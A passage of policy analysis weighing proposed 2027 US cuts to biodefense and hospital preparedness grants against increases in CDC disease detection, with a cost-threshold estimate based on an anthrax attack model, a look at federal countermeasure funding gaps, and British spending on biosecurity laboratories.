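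The first five programmes received almost $3.9 billion in 2026, more than 40 times BioWatch's budget. The 2027 request would cut all five while increasing funding for both CDC programmes that help detect disease. Part of the reduction is an accounting change, because about $105 million of BARDA's staff costs would move to another budget line, but the grants would lose funding.

The value of a warning depends on the response that those grants pay for. The CDC programme helps state and local health departments get medicines to people. AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that the same programme would take over work from the cancelled hospital grants, so it would have to do more work with less than half the money.

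The two cuts would save $625 million a year. If they delayed treatment from day 2 to day 3 in the anthrax model, the delay would cost $7.5 billion per attack, so the cuts would be worth making unless the yearly attack probability was above 8.3%. At the official value of life, the delay would cost roughly $133 billion and the threshold would fall to about 0.5%. Someone who accepts that value and puts the yearly risk at 1.25% should oppose the cuts on these grounds alone. Someone who puts it at 0.3% would also need to count the grants' usefulness in other emergencies to justify opposing them. Nobody knows whether the cuts would delay treatment by exactly one day, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the possible loss.

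Congress may not agree to the request. For 2026 the administration asked for $750 million for the stockpile, and Congress provided $1 billion.

The increases for detection are also smaller than they look. CDC estimates that its sequencing programme needs up to $175 million a year, and the temporary money supporting it will probably run out in the 2027 budget year, according to a letter from the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Part of the CDC request would pay for metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry, which, like other traveller testing, would help little after a release inside the country. The Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* focuses on the national wastewater programme, which senators from both parties have proposed to expand. New equipment also needs people to run it. Axios' *Infectious disease threats test public health* (2026) reported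 a warning that staff cuts had already weakened disease surveillance at federal, state and local levels. The administration says its proposed reductions would remove duplication and improve efficiency.

ASPR estimates that the country needs $66.9 billion to develop, buy and store medical countermeasures from 2025 to 2029, much more than any of these budgets. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, the agencies want $53.5 billion for the last three of those years and would receive $20 billion if funding stayed flat. That $33.5 billion gap is overstated by about $2 billion, because ASPR based its flat level on the administration's 2026 request instead of the amounts Congress actually gave it.

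The estimate also leaves out competing priorities, so it is no guide to what to drop if Congress provides only part of the money. Prashant Yadav, a medical supply specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the agencies couldn't set clear priorities because their responsibilities were divided. About 65% of the total would go to emerging infections and to products that work against several threats. That is reasonable when AI has made it harder to predict which organism an attacker might use, and the spending would also help in natural outbreaks.

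Britain is putting more of its money into laboratories. The Starmer government, which has since left office, announced over £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, with £1 billion for Weybridge, £580 million for Porton Down and £250 million for Harlow. It also promised around £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period, including vaccines, surveillance and the ability to test the whole population. Some of this money goes to detection, and a new wastewater system tests for 12 priority pathogens at 31 sites.

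The laboratories should speed up diagnosis and research for decades, but the Harlow site will not be fully operational until 2038. Protection that needs no warning receives very little funding by comparison. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers* competition in 2026 offered up to £2 million in total for three areas of work, only one of which was protective systems other than medicines.
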